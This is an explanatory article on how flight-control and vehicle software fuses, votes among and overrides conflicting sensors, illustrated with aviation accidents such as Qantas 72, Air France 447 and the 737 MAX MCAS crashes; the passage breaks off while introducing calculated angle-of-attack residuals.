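# How AI controllers arbitrate between conflicting sensors, and when they may override them

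## What does it mean for sensors to conflict, and what counts as overriding one?

Cars, aircraft and robots carry several sensors, partly so that they still have the measurements they need if one fails. But the sensors sometimes contradict one another, and software has to decide what to act on. Suppose an aircraft's three altimeters read 1,000, 1,004 and 1,300 metres. Their mean is about 1,101 metres, which matches none of the readings. Their median, the middle value, is 1,004 metres, and would still be 1,004 if the highest reading were 13,000. Using the mean gives an outlier a third of the weight, while using the median assumes in advance that a lone outlier should hardly count. That assumption is usually sensible, but if the 1,300-metre reading is correct, the mean is about 200 metres wrong and the median almost 300.

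A controller is the software that turns sensor readings into commands to a vehicle, aircraft or robot. Its state estimate is its current best value for a quantity such as position, speed or altitude, and sensor fusion combines several readings into one such estimate. Redundancy means having more than one source for the same quantity, as with the three altimeters. Arbitration means deciding how much weight to give each source when the sources disagree.

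### When a difference becomes a conflict

Two sound altimeters rarely read exactly the same. Each adds some random error, whose typical size engineers express as a standard deviation, σ. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the standard way to fuse two readings z₁ and z₂ of one quantity, which is to weight each by its precision, 1/σ²:

estimate = (z₁σ₂² + z₂σ₁²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

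variance of the estimate = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The combined variance is smaller than that of either sensor alone, which is a large part of why engineers fuse sensors. But the second expression does not include the readings. Take one altimeter with a σ of 5 metres and another with a σ of 10. If they read 1,000 and 1,010 metres, the fused altitude is 1,002 metres, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 metres. If they read 1,000 and 1,300, the fused altitude is 1,060 metres and the standard deviation is still about 4.5. The formula assumes that both instruments work as specified, so it gives the same narrow uncertainty even when the fused altitude is inconsistent with both readings.

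So a controller needs a separate check on whether the readings are consistent with each other. For a controller, sensors conflict when their readings differ by more than their known errors can plausibly explain. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₂²), here about 11 metres. A gap of 10 metres is therefore ordinary noise, while a gap of 300 metres, nearly 27 standard deviations, is too large to put down to chance.

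Sensor conflict is often less clear-cut than it is with altimeters. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* separates competitive fusion, where redundant sensors measure the same quantity, from complementary fusion, where they cover different aspects of the world. Radar, for instance, measures distance well and sideways position less well, while a camera does the reverse. A radar and a camera can contradict each other only after software has turned both outputs into statements about the same thing, such as whether a car is standing 40 metres ahead.

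### Why two sensors cannot settle it

Let x be the true altitude, and let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of two altimeters. The difference between their readings is (x + e₁) − (x + e₂) = e₁ − e₂, so the true altitude cancels out. If the altimeters read 1,000 and 1,300 metres, the second could be 300 metres too high, the first could be 300 metres too low, or both could be somewhat wrong. The difference is the same in every case, so it doesn't show which altimeter is wrong. For the same reason, an old maxim tells sailors to take one chronometer to sea, or three, but never two.

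The same problem occurs in much newer systems. In collective perception, cars send each other their detections by radio, so a car may have two estimates of another vehicle's position, one from its own sensors and one from the messages. *The Value of Disagreement* (2026) examines cases where the two estimates differ but are about equally certain. It recommends giving such objects higher priority without assuming that the car's own sensors are more reliable. These cases were rare under ideal conditions, making up around 0.4% to 0.5% of all object states in a 900-second simulation with identical sensors on every car and perfect radio.

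NASA's F-8 research jet carried some of its flight-control sensors in pairs. *Dual redundant sensor FDI techniques applied to the NASA F8C DFBW aircraft* (FDI is failure detection and identification, DFBW digital fly-by-wire) describes a two-step method for finding a failed sensor. A difference between the paired outputs shows that one has failed, and instruments of other types then help identify which. The paper also provides a separate, periodic test for failures common to both sensors of a pair. This test is needed because if both altimeters read 300 metres too high, the difference between them is zero.

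A third sensor does not solve that last problem. Several sensors can agree and still be wrong, as Military Aerospace's *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* points out, because one cause can affect them all. Adding a sensor is also not always an option. *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* (2013), which deals with industrial plants, gives the example of pressure vessels whose walls extra sensors might weaken. It also describes how checking one kind of sensor against another can go wrong: if a failed temperature sensor is the reference for a velocity sensor, the system will report that the velocity sensor has failed.

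Fault-detection software can sometimes trace a fault to a set of components and sensors but cannot narrow it down further. *AI Space Cortex* (2025), a paper on an experimental system for space robots, calls such a set an ambiguity group. If a machine has two altimeters and nothing else to check them against, they form an ambiguity group of two. More sensors can shrink these groups, but designers have to plan for that while designing the machine.

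### Four causes of conflict

The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 uses "fault" more narrowly than everyday speech, which applies the word to any bad reading. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) set out the standard's three terms in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the correct one. A failure is the end of the component's intended behaviour. If ice blocks the air inlet of a pressure altimeter and the reading is off by 300 metres, the blockage is the fault and the 300-metre discrepancy is the error.

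The simplest cause of conflict is a broken sensor, such as one with dead pixels, a weakening laser or a crashed driver. Faults can also leave the hardware intact. Possenti and colleagues include calibration faults, where a sensor has shifted slightly on its mount, and software faults, where data arrive late or an old frame repeats. If a camera frame arrives 0.1 seconds late, a car travelling at 30 metres per second appears 3 metres from its current position. In such cases, each sensor can look healthy on its own, and the conflict appears only when software compares their readings.

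A working sensor can also be operating outside its limits. Replacing a camera that can't see through thick fog would not help, and unlike a broken camera, it will work normally again when the fog lifts. The standards treat fog under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from the limits of what a system can do, rather than as a fault.

Two working sensors can also disagree because they measure different things. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-legged robot that often had this problem when mapping the terrain ahead with lidar (a laser rangefinder) or stereo cameras. Depth sensors cannot tell soft vegetation from rigid ground, and in snow they may report the top of the snow while the robot's legs sink below it. In grass, the lidar correctly measures the top of the grass and the leg correctly finds the ground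 beneath. The mistake is to treat both measurements as the height of the surface that will bear the robot's weight.

The remaining cause is deception, where somebody manipulates a signal or alters the data on its way to the controller. The sensor may be untouched. Unlike the other causes, deception is deliberate, so an attacker can shape the error to pass whatever check the controller applies.

A controller is not given these labels. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*, stress that one symptom can have several sources, and that the sensor data alone are often not enough to identify which. Causes can also combine, as when a cracked lens lets in moisture that then condenses. Zhao and colleagues also list faults in the vehicle itself, which can produce anomalous readings from a working sensor. If a wheel-speed sensor drops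 to zero while the other three read 80 kilometres per hour, the sensor may have failed, or the wheel may have locked, in which case the odd reading is correct and the most useful one on the car.

### Grades of override

A controller overrides a sensor when it treats the sensor as less reliable than usual and acts on something other than its reading. Always giving a noisy sensor a weight of 20% is not an override, because that is how the controller normally uses it. The same is true of taking the median of three altimeters, even though the median uses only one of the three readings at any instant.

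The mildest form of override is to give a sensor less weight. Suppose two altimeters, each with a σ of 5 metres, read 1,000 and 1,300 metres, and other evidence suggests that the higher reading is wrong. With equal weights, the estimate is 1,150 metres. If the controller raises the assumed σ of the higher-reading altimeter from 5 to 50 metres, that altimeter's weight falls from a half to about 1%, and the estimate becomes 1,003 metres. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives the example of rain on a camera. The system raises the camera's assumed error and relies more on radar. Once the rain clears and the camera's readings fit again, its weight recovers automatically.

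Next, the controller can reject a single reading, dropping the 1,300 and judging the altimeter's next reading afresh. Excluding the sensor is more drastic, because none of its readings count until a rule or person reinstates it. The textbook recommends that a system with redundancy keep the less healthy sensors running in the background, which at least makes it possible to detect when one has recovered.

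In the most extreme form of override, the controller replaces the sensor's reading with an estimate. For example, it might calculate altitude from the last good reading and the vertical speed since then. Engineers use the term "analytical redundancy" for calculating a value from other measurements and a model, which is also a way to check sensors that are still in use. When the estimate replaces a sensor, it tends to get worse with time. An error of 0.5 metres per second in vertical speed becomes an altitude error of 30 metres after a minute, and there may be no direct measurement left to reveal it.

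The order from mild to severe reflects how hard each step is to undo more than its immediate effect. Giving a sensor a weight of 1% produces nearly the same altitude as rejecting it outright. Mild overrides are easy to miss, however. Possenti and colleagues note that fusion methods that down-weight degraded inputs can mask the degradation without identifying the faulty sensor, so a car may drive on smoothly with a camera that needs repair.

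### Two ways to be wrong

A controller can err by accepting a bad reading or by rejecting a good one, and the second error is a wrongful override. A good reading is one that is correct about the quantity the controller needs. For example, a legged robot stepping into grass needs the height of the ground, so its controller can rightly discount a lidar reading that accurately measures the top of the grass.

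With a fixed amount of information, making one error rarer makes the other more common. Suppose again that two altimeters each have a σ of 5 metres, so that their difference has a σ of about 7, and that a fault adds 15 metres to one of them. The controller compares them ten times a second and raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a threshold. (The figures assume bell-curve errors that are independent from one comparison to the next.)

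| Alarm threshold | False alarms, both sensors sound | Chance of missing the 15-metre fault in one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 14 metres (2σ) | 4.6%, about one every 2 seconds | 45% |
| 21 metres (3σ) | 0.27%, about one every 37 seconds | 81% |

Neither row is acceptable for an aircraft. The controller needs more information, and the easiest way to get it is to wait. Averaging ten successive differences cuts the noise to about 2.2 metres, and with a threshold of 7.5 metres both error rates then drop below one in a thousand. Averaging delays the decision by a second, during which the controller may be acting on the bad altimeter. Better sensors, or more of them, would also help. *AI Space Cortex* describes the same settings in its fault-detection software, one tolerance for the size of an inconsistency and another for how long it persists. It says that engineers on a flight mission tune them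 by balancing false alarms against missed detections. The right settings depend on how much harm each error does, which changes with the situation. Losing a good altimeter is a nuisance in level cruise but could be far worse on approach in cloud.

### Hand-written and learned arbitration

The methods so far could all be rules written by an engineer, such as taking the median, rejecting anything beyond 3σ, or excluding a sensor after ten rejections. Arbitration can also be learned. A learned controller is a controller, or part of one, whose behaviour comes from training instead of written rules. Miki and colleagues trained a neural network in simulation on incomplete, biased and noisy terrain data, and it learned how much to rely on the terrain map and how much on the robot's sense of its own body and legs. They contrast this with earlier walking controllers, which either did without vision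 outdoors or added hand-written reflex rules. Many machines combine the two approaches. For example, a trained network may find the cars in a camera image, and a hand-written filter may then weigh those detections against the radar.

Most of the accidents from which engineers have learned about sensor conflict involved hand-written rules, especially in aviation. Evidence about learned arbitration comes largely from experiments on walking robots and the perception networks of self-driving cars. Both kinds of controller can accept a bad reading or reject a good one, so an accident with one can reveal a risk in the other. But after an accident with a hand-written rule, investigators can usually find the threshold that caused the reading to be accepted or rejected. A network that scales its inputs up and down continuously may have no such threshold, and no single moment when the override began.

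## How do aircraft vote among redundant sensors, and how can the vote go wrong?

When two sensors disagree, a third can often show which is wrong. If only two of three altimeters agree, the odd one out is probably wrong, and software can act on that without knowing the cause. Airliners therefore carry many of their most important sensors in threes, and their flight computers choose among the readings by a procedure called triplex voting. The rules are short and written by hand, and they fail so rarely that investigators can study each failure individually.

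### From three readings to one

The Airbus A330 has one of the best-documented voting rules, because the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had to reconstruct it after an accident. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight control computers pick a value to use immediately from each set of three readings, which for most quantities is the median. If a source's reading differs from the median by more than a threshold for longer than a set period (the confirmation time), the computers reject that source for the rest of the flight without notifying the crew.

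In the earlier example, three altimeters read 1,000, 1,004 and 1,300 metres. Suppose the threshold is 50 metres and the confirmation time is one second. The readings differ from the median of 1,004 by 4, 0 and 296 metres, so only the third is over the threshold. The computer uses the median during the confirmation time, so the bad reading does no harm. If the third altimeter recovers after half a second, it stays in the vote. Otherwise, the computer drops it and continues with the other two, and any later disagreement between them is a tie.

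The median works well here because it always lies between the readings of the two working sensors, whatever a single faulty one reads. It is also a good reference for deciding which readings to reject. The mean of these readings is about 1,101 metres, and the two working altimeters differ from it by 101 and 97 metres. With a 50-metre threshold, a computer that compared each reading with the mean would reject all three. According to BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from Germany's air accident investigators, the Airbus A321 compares its angle-of-attack readings with the mean of all three. (The report is a translation, so "mean" may be a rendering of "middle value".) A rule like that needs a wide threshold, or a large fault in one sensor will cause the computer to reject the working ones too.

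Voting among sensors does not protect against a fault in the computer that does the voting. Each of the A330's three primary flight computers therefore has two channels, with separate processors, memories and power supplies. The command channel calculates, for example, how far to move the elevators (the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down). The monitoring channel repeats the calculation and compares the results. If they differ by too much for too long, the computer stops performing that task and another computer takes over. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but from the same specification. Comparing the channels can catch a coding mistake or a failing processor, but it may miss a mistake in the specification, since both teams would reproduce it.

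Voting assumes that faults are independent, so that two sensors seldom go wrong together, and that the majority is right whenever the computers take a vote. It also assumes that once the software has identified a bad source, it will keep ignoring that source for as long as the source stays bad. This last assumption gets less attention than the others, and it was the one that failed on Qantas Flight 72.

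### Qantas Flight 72

Angle of attack is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the A330's computers automatically push the nose down when they calculate that the angle is too high. A falsely high value can therefore make the aircraft dive when it is flying normally.

The A330 has three angle-of-attack probes, each feeding its own air data unit. Probe 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and probes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, the two right-hand probes can make similar errors and outvote the correct one on the left. Something like this happened in December 1991 on a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight control system. Two probes on one side were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the third, which was correct. The computers were using a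 rule carried over from the smaller A320, and Airbus replaced it.

Under the new rule, the computers used the average of probes 1 and 2 for this quantity instead of the median, limited how fast that average could change, and kept probe 3 as a check. If probe 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median of the three, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then took one sample of the current average without comparing the probes again or limiting its rate of change. Airbus required a fresh value at that point because it considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could safely fly on an old one while manoeuvring. By then, a single short spike would be over, and a probe that stayed wrong would already be out of use, because the ordinary check ran in parallel and rejected such a probe after one second. But the rule could not handle a spike that ended within a second, followed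 by another that was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out.

On 7 October 2008 an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth met exactly that pattern. At 04:40:26 UTC, in smooth air at 37,000 feet, air data unit 1 began to send out brief false values marked as valid. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. The computers filtered out nearly all the angle-of-attack spikes for the next two minutes, until 04:42:27. Airbus afterwards reproduced the recorded elevator movement in simulation with the following sequence:

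| Time from start of first spike | Probe 1 channel | Probe 2 channel | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | normal | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | first spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held from before |
| Up to 1.2 seconds | first spike ends within a second | 2.3° | 2.3°, still held |
| 1.2 to about 1.6 seconds | second spike, 50.6° | 2.3° | 26°, the average |
| After about 1.6 seconds | normal | 2.3° | falls gradually from 26° |

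Two automatic functions, one to prevent stalling and one to counter the nose's tendency to rise at high speed, responded to the 26° value by together moving the elevators 10° in the nose-down direction. For about 1.8 seconds the captain's sidestick had no effect. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, the aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain could return it to its altitude, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. A second, weaker pitch-down followed at 04:45:08, which Airbus could reproduce only with at least four spikes and two holding periods. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

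Two of the three units worked normally throughout, so an ordinary median would have stayed close to 2.3° and the aircraft would have flown on. Averaging also kept the fault from triggering the computers' plausibility limit, which would have switched off the anti-stall function if the value in use had exceeded 30°. The faulty reading was 50.6°, but averaging it with a correct 2.3° brought the value back under the limit. ATSB lists range checks on the individual readings among the features that could have prevented the accident or reduced its effect.

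The command and monitoring channels detected a problem but registered it as a computer fault. The two channels read the probes at slightly different moments, and because the value was jumping, they calculated different elevator positions. Primary computer 1 lost control of the elevators, and computer 3, which took over as master, shut down within seconds. After the second pitch-down, the system fell back to a mode with fewer automatic protections, which could not produce a dive as strong as the first. The cross-check limited the damage by disqualifying computers that were in fact working as specified.

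The pilots had little chance of preventing the first dive, because they would have had to switch off the air data part of unit 1 within two minutes, and no message identified it as faulty. Airbus later issued a procedure for this failure. When it happened on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, the crew followed the procedure and switched off the air data part after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive.

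By the end of 2009, A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only time that false data from one unit had caused such a dive. The rate was about 3.6 dives per 100 million flight hours, which the ATSB found to be within the certification limit for an event of this severity. A rate estimated from one event is imprecise, and if such events occur at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in a billion hours to one in five million. The spiking fault was also rare, with three known cases in over 128 million hours of unit operation. One of those, in 2006, involved the same unit on the same aircraft, and the spikes continued for half an hour without any reported effect on the flight path. Whether a spiking unit caused a dive depended on how its spikes were spaced.

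Airbus's engineers had considered spikes when they redesigned the rule, and concluded that it could cope with any failure of a single unit. In their experience, a flight had very few spikes, if any, and the supplier's failure analysis did not list repeated spikes, so nobody had a reason to simulate them. The ATSB thinks that systematically testing all kinds of input would probably have exposed the flaw, especially if the tests had covered transitions between the rule's modes. Such testing would have been feasible for one small rule. The replacement rule still averages probes 1 and 2, but it has no holding period, and if a probe keeps oscillating, the rule rejects it for the rest of the flight.

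### Malaysia Airlines Flight 124

The majority of sources on Qantas 72 were right, but the computers detected a bad source, ignored it for 1.2 seconds and then accepted it again without checking. An accident investigation three years earlier had found a similar failing, in which computers accepted a bad source again after four years.

On 1 August 2005, Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, a Boeing 777, was climbing out of Perth for Kuala Lumpur. Its air data and inertial unit had six accelerometers, more than it needed, so that it could keep working if some failed. One had failed in June 2001, and the unit had stayed in service. When a second accelerometer failed on the day of the flight, a software error let the unit use the first one's output again. The false accelerations went to the autopilot and the primary flight computers. Near 38,000 feet the aircraft pitched up and climbed to about 41,000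 feet, while its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots and the stall warning went off. The crew returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt.

The software correctly identified the fault and excluded the accelerometer at first, but the record of the fault should have lasted until someone replaced the part. Extra sensors let this kind of error persist for a long time, because it has no effect until another sensor fails.

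### When the majority is wrong

Taking the median of three sensors protects against one bad reading only if the other two are sound. If two probes stick at 4.2° and 4.6°, the median stays between those values whatever the third probe reads, so the vote rejects a correct reading outside that range. Two unrelated faults at the same time are very unlikely, and voting relies on this. But a common-cause fault, in which one cause makes several sensors wrong together, can defeat the vote.

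An A320 that crashed off Perpignan, France, on 27 November 2008 had such a fault. According to Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report by the French investigators (the BEA), workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft with high-pressure water three days earlier, probably without properly covering the angle-of-attack probes. Water got into at least two of them and froze at about 32,000 feet. Probes 1 and 2 stuck at 4.2° and 3.7°, which are normal angles for cruising. The BEA's *Information Sheet I* confirms that they stayed there for the rest of the flight.

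The aircraft was at the end of a lease, and the crew were checking its systems before handing it back. One check was to slow down until the anti-stall protection activated. The captain pulled the sidestick all the way back and waited, but the protection could not activate because the two probes still showed a cruising angle. It would also have stopped the automatic trim from raising the nose any further. Without it, the trim kept moving the horizontal stabiliser until it was fully nose-up. At 99 knots, the third probe set off the stall warning.

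So the third probe was working, and its reading reached the warning system, but that reading could not trigger the protection. BFU explains that on the A321, a sister model, the flight computers calculate from probes 1 and 2 until they reject one of them. If the A320 followed the same rule, the correct reading from probe 3 made no difference to the protection, whether or not the computers had rejected it.

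The vote was only part of the reason the aircraft crashed. The Airbus manual sets a minimum height of about 10,000 feet for this check, but the crew began it while descending through about 4,000. They had no specific training for such flights, and had been improvising since a controller refused them the airspace they needed. After the stall warning, the captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward, but the flight control system then fell back to its most basic mode, in which the pilots had to trim by hand. The cockpit displayed a message about this, but the captain neither trimmed nor reduced the thrust. With the stabiliser still fully nose-up, pushing the stick was not enough. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first warning, killing all seven people on board. At a safe height, the crew would have had much more time to recover, even with the same frozen probes.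 They had deliberately flown close to a stall to test the protection that backs up pilots there, but it was no longer working.

At Perpignan, a protection failed to act because the frozen readings were too low. Six years later, frozen readings on an A321 were too high and triggered the protection when it should not have acted.

The A321 left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. As it climbed, angle-of-attack probes 1 and 2 froze within about a minute of each other at roughly 4.5°, an acceptable value at the time. But the angle at which the protection starts to act gets smaller as the aircraft flies faster, and by Mach 0.675 it had fallen to 4.2°, below the frozen value. The protection came on as soon as the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot. It pushed the nose down to reduce the measured angle, which could not change because the probes were frozen. The descent reached about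 4,000 feet per minute before the commander took over and pulled fully back, levelling off at 27,000 feet. About a minute into the upset, the computers rejected the third air data unit because its angle of attack differed too much from the other two. This override was wrong, since probe 3 was the only one giving a correct reading.

For most of the next hour the commander had to hold the stick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level. An onboard fault message listed probe 3. Technicians on the ground suggested looking up the three readings and, if necessary, switching off unit 3. The crew did so, and nothing changed. After reviewing the values, the technicians suggested that probes 1 and 2 might have frozen. The crew switched off unit 2, the system dropped to a mode without the protection, and the aircraft flew normally again and landed safely. According to BFU, switching off one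 unit was enough only because the computers had already rejected unit 3, so they now had one unit fewer than the protection needs.

The commander was fairly lucky that the aircraft wasn't flying faster. Pulling the stick back commands a higher angle of attack, up to a maximum that falls as speed increases. At Mach 0.675 that maximum was 5.8°, well above the frozen reading. By Mach 0.79, it took about two-thirds of full back stick to fly level. Airbus warned operators that in such a case the nose might keep dropping even with the stick fully back, as expected once the maximum falls below the frozen reading. It took two bad probes to force the A321's nose down, but one was enough on the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019.

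On 8 December 2014, Airbus issued a procedure recommending that crews in this situation switch off two of the three air data units. Crews do not need to identify the bad probes, because losing any two units disables the protection. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure mandatory the next day, in Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2014-0266-E, and issued a similar directive for the A330 and A340. Later directives addressed the probes themselves. EASA's *Navigation* (2015), on replacing them, superseded the emergency directive in May 2015, and EASA's *Navigation* (2018) is the third revision of the directive that followed it. In the United States, a rule published by the US Department of Transportation also required airlines to replace certain probes, and other rules required new software for the flight computers. According to the US Department of Transportation, one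 of these software rules added monitoring meant to better detect blocked probes, including several blocked at once.

### How unlikely is a double fault?

The ATSB reports that Airbus's safety assessments for the A320 and the later A330 and A340 included the case of two air data units giving similar false angles at the same time. For the A330 and A340, Airbus used failure analyses from the units' makers to put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The A321 incident involved the same combination of false readings, but they began in the probes.

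An invented example shows how a calculation like this can mislead. Suppose each probe fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, the chance that two of the three fail in the same hour is about 3 × (1/100,000)², or one in three billion. Now suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables a second probe, such as a careless rinse. Double failures then occur about once in three million hours, roughly a thousand times as often. Making the individual probes more reliable helps much less than the first calculation implies, unless it also removes the shared cause. That cause can be hard to find. The manufacturer examined the A321's probes with BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage.

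The four cases broke different assumptions:

| Case | What failed | Were the faults independent? | Was the majority right? | Did exclusion work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia 124, 2005 | Two of six accelerometers, four years apart | Apparently | Yes | No, the unit used a known bad sensor again |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | One of three air data units | Only one fault | Yes | No, it lapsed after 1.2 seconds |
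| Perpignan, 2008 | Two of three probes | No, one rinse affected both | No | The frozen probes stayed in use |
| A321, 2014 | Two of three probes | Very unlikely, given the timing | No | It removed the correct source |

The entries in the last column conflict. Making exclusions permanent would have helped on the Malaysian and Qantas flights, but on the A321 the permanent exclusion was the mistake, and every later vote would have confirmed it. A longer confirmation time would not have helped either, because the two frozen probes kept agreeing for about an hour and a half. Their readings stayed constant while the aircraft climbed, turned and changed speed, which showed they were faulty. Comparing sensors at one instant cannot reveal this; each probe has to be checked against its own recent readings or against what the aircraft is doing.

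All four systems followed hand-written rules, so none of these cases shows how a learned controller would have behaved. But a network trained only on examples where one sensor fails at a time would probably also learn to favour the majority. Nobody would have written that assumption down, so it would be harder to find afterwards than a written rule such as a 1.2-second timer.

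## What can a controller do when two sensors disagree and there is no third?

A controller with only two readings cannot settle a disagreement by voting. It can stop the function that needs the reading, hand the decision to a person, or calculate a third value from other measurements. Boeing and its regulators have considered all three options for the 737 MAX, which has two angle-of-attack vanes, compared with three probes on the Airbus aircraft in the previous section.

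### Giving up the function

The 737 MAX's engines are bigger than its predecessor's and sit higher and further forward. Near a stall and in tight turns, they make the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack gets too high. It works only in manual flight with the flaps up. The US Federal Aviation Administration's review (FAA, 2020) found that a false reading from a single angle-of-attack vane was enough to activate the original version. The aircraft had a second vane, but MCAS did not compare the two, so it could not detect a disagreement between them.

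Lion Air Flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, one angle-of-attack vane gave a falsely high reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Lion Air vane was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated.

Much of the danger came from MCAS repeating its commands. One command could move the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5° in about nine seconds. Pilots could trim the nose back up with a switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it issued another command if the vane still read high. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position, so if a pilot reversed only 1.5° of each 2.5°, the stabiliser would be 4° further nose-down after four rounds. Eventually the crew could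 not hold the nose up with the column alone.

In the redesign, the flight control computers compare the readings from the two vanes. If the readings differ by more than 5.5° for longer than a set time, the computers switch off MCAS and the related speed-trim function for the rest of the flight, without trying to work out which vane is wrong. Boeing chose 5.5° to allow for tolerances in the vanes and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose.

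Below 5.5°, the software takes the median of the two vane readings and its own previous output. The output moves only when both readings are above it or both are below it, and then it moves to the nearer one. This keeps the output still when one vane is steady and the other wobbles around it, which is the purpose of the rule.

The rule works less well when the error is constant. Suppose the right vane reads 5° too high, just inside the limit, and the last output was 3°. If the true angle rises to 10°, the vanes read 10° and 15°, and the middle value is 10°, which is correct. If the true angle then falls to 2°, the vanes read 2° and 7°, the previous output is 10°, and the middle value is 7°, which is 5° too high. Using the previous output can smooth out a wobble, but it doesn't show which vane is right.

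Boeing also limited the harm that such an error can do. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack goes from low to high, so a vane stuck at a high value cannot trigger it repeatedly. Another limit ensures that the pilots can still control the nose with the column.

MCAS still runs on a single vane in one case. If a vane's electrical circuit fails, the aircraft detects the fault and the computers use the other vane. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because one false activation would now be limited to 2.5°. This is reasonable because the detected fault shows which vane to ignore, but the computers then have no second vane to check the remaining one against.

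Standing down suits MCAS because the aircraft seldom needs it. Satcom Guru's *737 aoa and redundancy* (2019), from a specialist blog, gives the general principle that after a failure, it is safer for a system to do nothing than to do the wrong thing. But switching off MCAS does not stop other systems from using the bad vane. A false angle can corrupt the airspeed and altitude displays on the vane's side, and can set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Some functions, such as measuring airspeed, are also too important to give up for long, so a person or another system has to take over.

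### Handing the decision to the crew

A person can help if they have information the controller lacks, or if they can take an action that is safe whichever sensor is wrong. The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They followed the checklist for a runaway stabiliser and cut power to the trim motor, which disabled MCAS without their needing to know which vane had failed. They then continued to their destination.

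The FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew with no prior warning could handle the failure. One crew's success was weak evidence for this, especially as another crew had already failed. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised version of the checklist as an interim measure, and the Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later. For the redesign, the FAA required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the pilots carry out a procedure.

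Pilots are also at a disadvantage if nobody tells them that the sensors disagree. The 737 MAX had an "AOA DISAGREE" message, but it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Since the redesign, it works on every 737 MAX and appears when the vanes differ by more than 10° for more than 10 seconds. A steady difference of 7° switches off MCAS and lights a "SPEED TRIM FAIL" warning, but is too small to trigger "AOA DISAGREE".

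Air France Flight 447 is the best-known case of a controller handing control to the pilots because its sensors disagreed. On 1 June 2009, the A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. It had three airspeed sources, but voting among three doesn't work when their readings are mutually inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched from their normal mode to one without automatic stall protection.

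The aircraft was still flying normally. The crew had working engines and controls, a correct pitch display, and a procedure that told them to hold a set pitch and thrust until the airspeed readings came back. Like the Lion Air checklist, the procedure did not require them to decide which sensor was right. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew did not recover from the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

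BEA investigators concluded that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, made inputs that destabilised the aircraft, and did not recognise the stall. One contributing factor they listed was that the cockpit did not clearly show the airspeed inconsistencies the computers had identified. They also criticised the assumption by designers and regulators that, after the handover, a surprised crew would first keep the aircraft under control and then diagnose the problem. If the crew are too surprised to keep control, the rest of that plan fails too.

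A second override made the situation more confusing. The A330 treats its angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, because the probes need moving air to work properly. In the stall, the nose was so high relative to the airflow that the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. The system wrongly rejected the readings, since the angle really was extreme, and the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured airspeed rose and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm.

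Both aircraft used hand-written rules, but a learned controller that hands control to the crew when its uncertainty is high would rely on them in the same way. The crew would need to know what had failed and have a safe action to take before they had worked out why it failed.

### Calculating a third opinion

The alternative is analytical redundancy, which means calculating the value from other measurements. Engineers often call this calculated source a virtual sensor. An FAA technical report, quoted on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, describes a simple way to calculate the angle of attack as the angle between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going.

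For an aircraft with its wings level in still air, this is

α̂ = θ − γ, with sin γ = vertical speed / airspeed

Here α̂ is the calculated angle of attack, θ is the pitch angle (how far the nose points above the horizon), and γ is the climb angle. Gyroscopes and accelerometers supply the pitch and, with help from satellite positioning, can also supply the vertical speed. If the nose is 5° above the horizon and the aircraft climbs at 5 metres per second with an airspeed of 150 metres per second, γ is 1.9° and the calculated angle of attack is 3.1°.

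The residual of each vane is its reading minus the calculated value:

r = α (measured) − α̂

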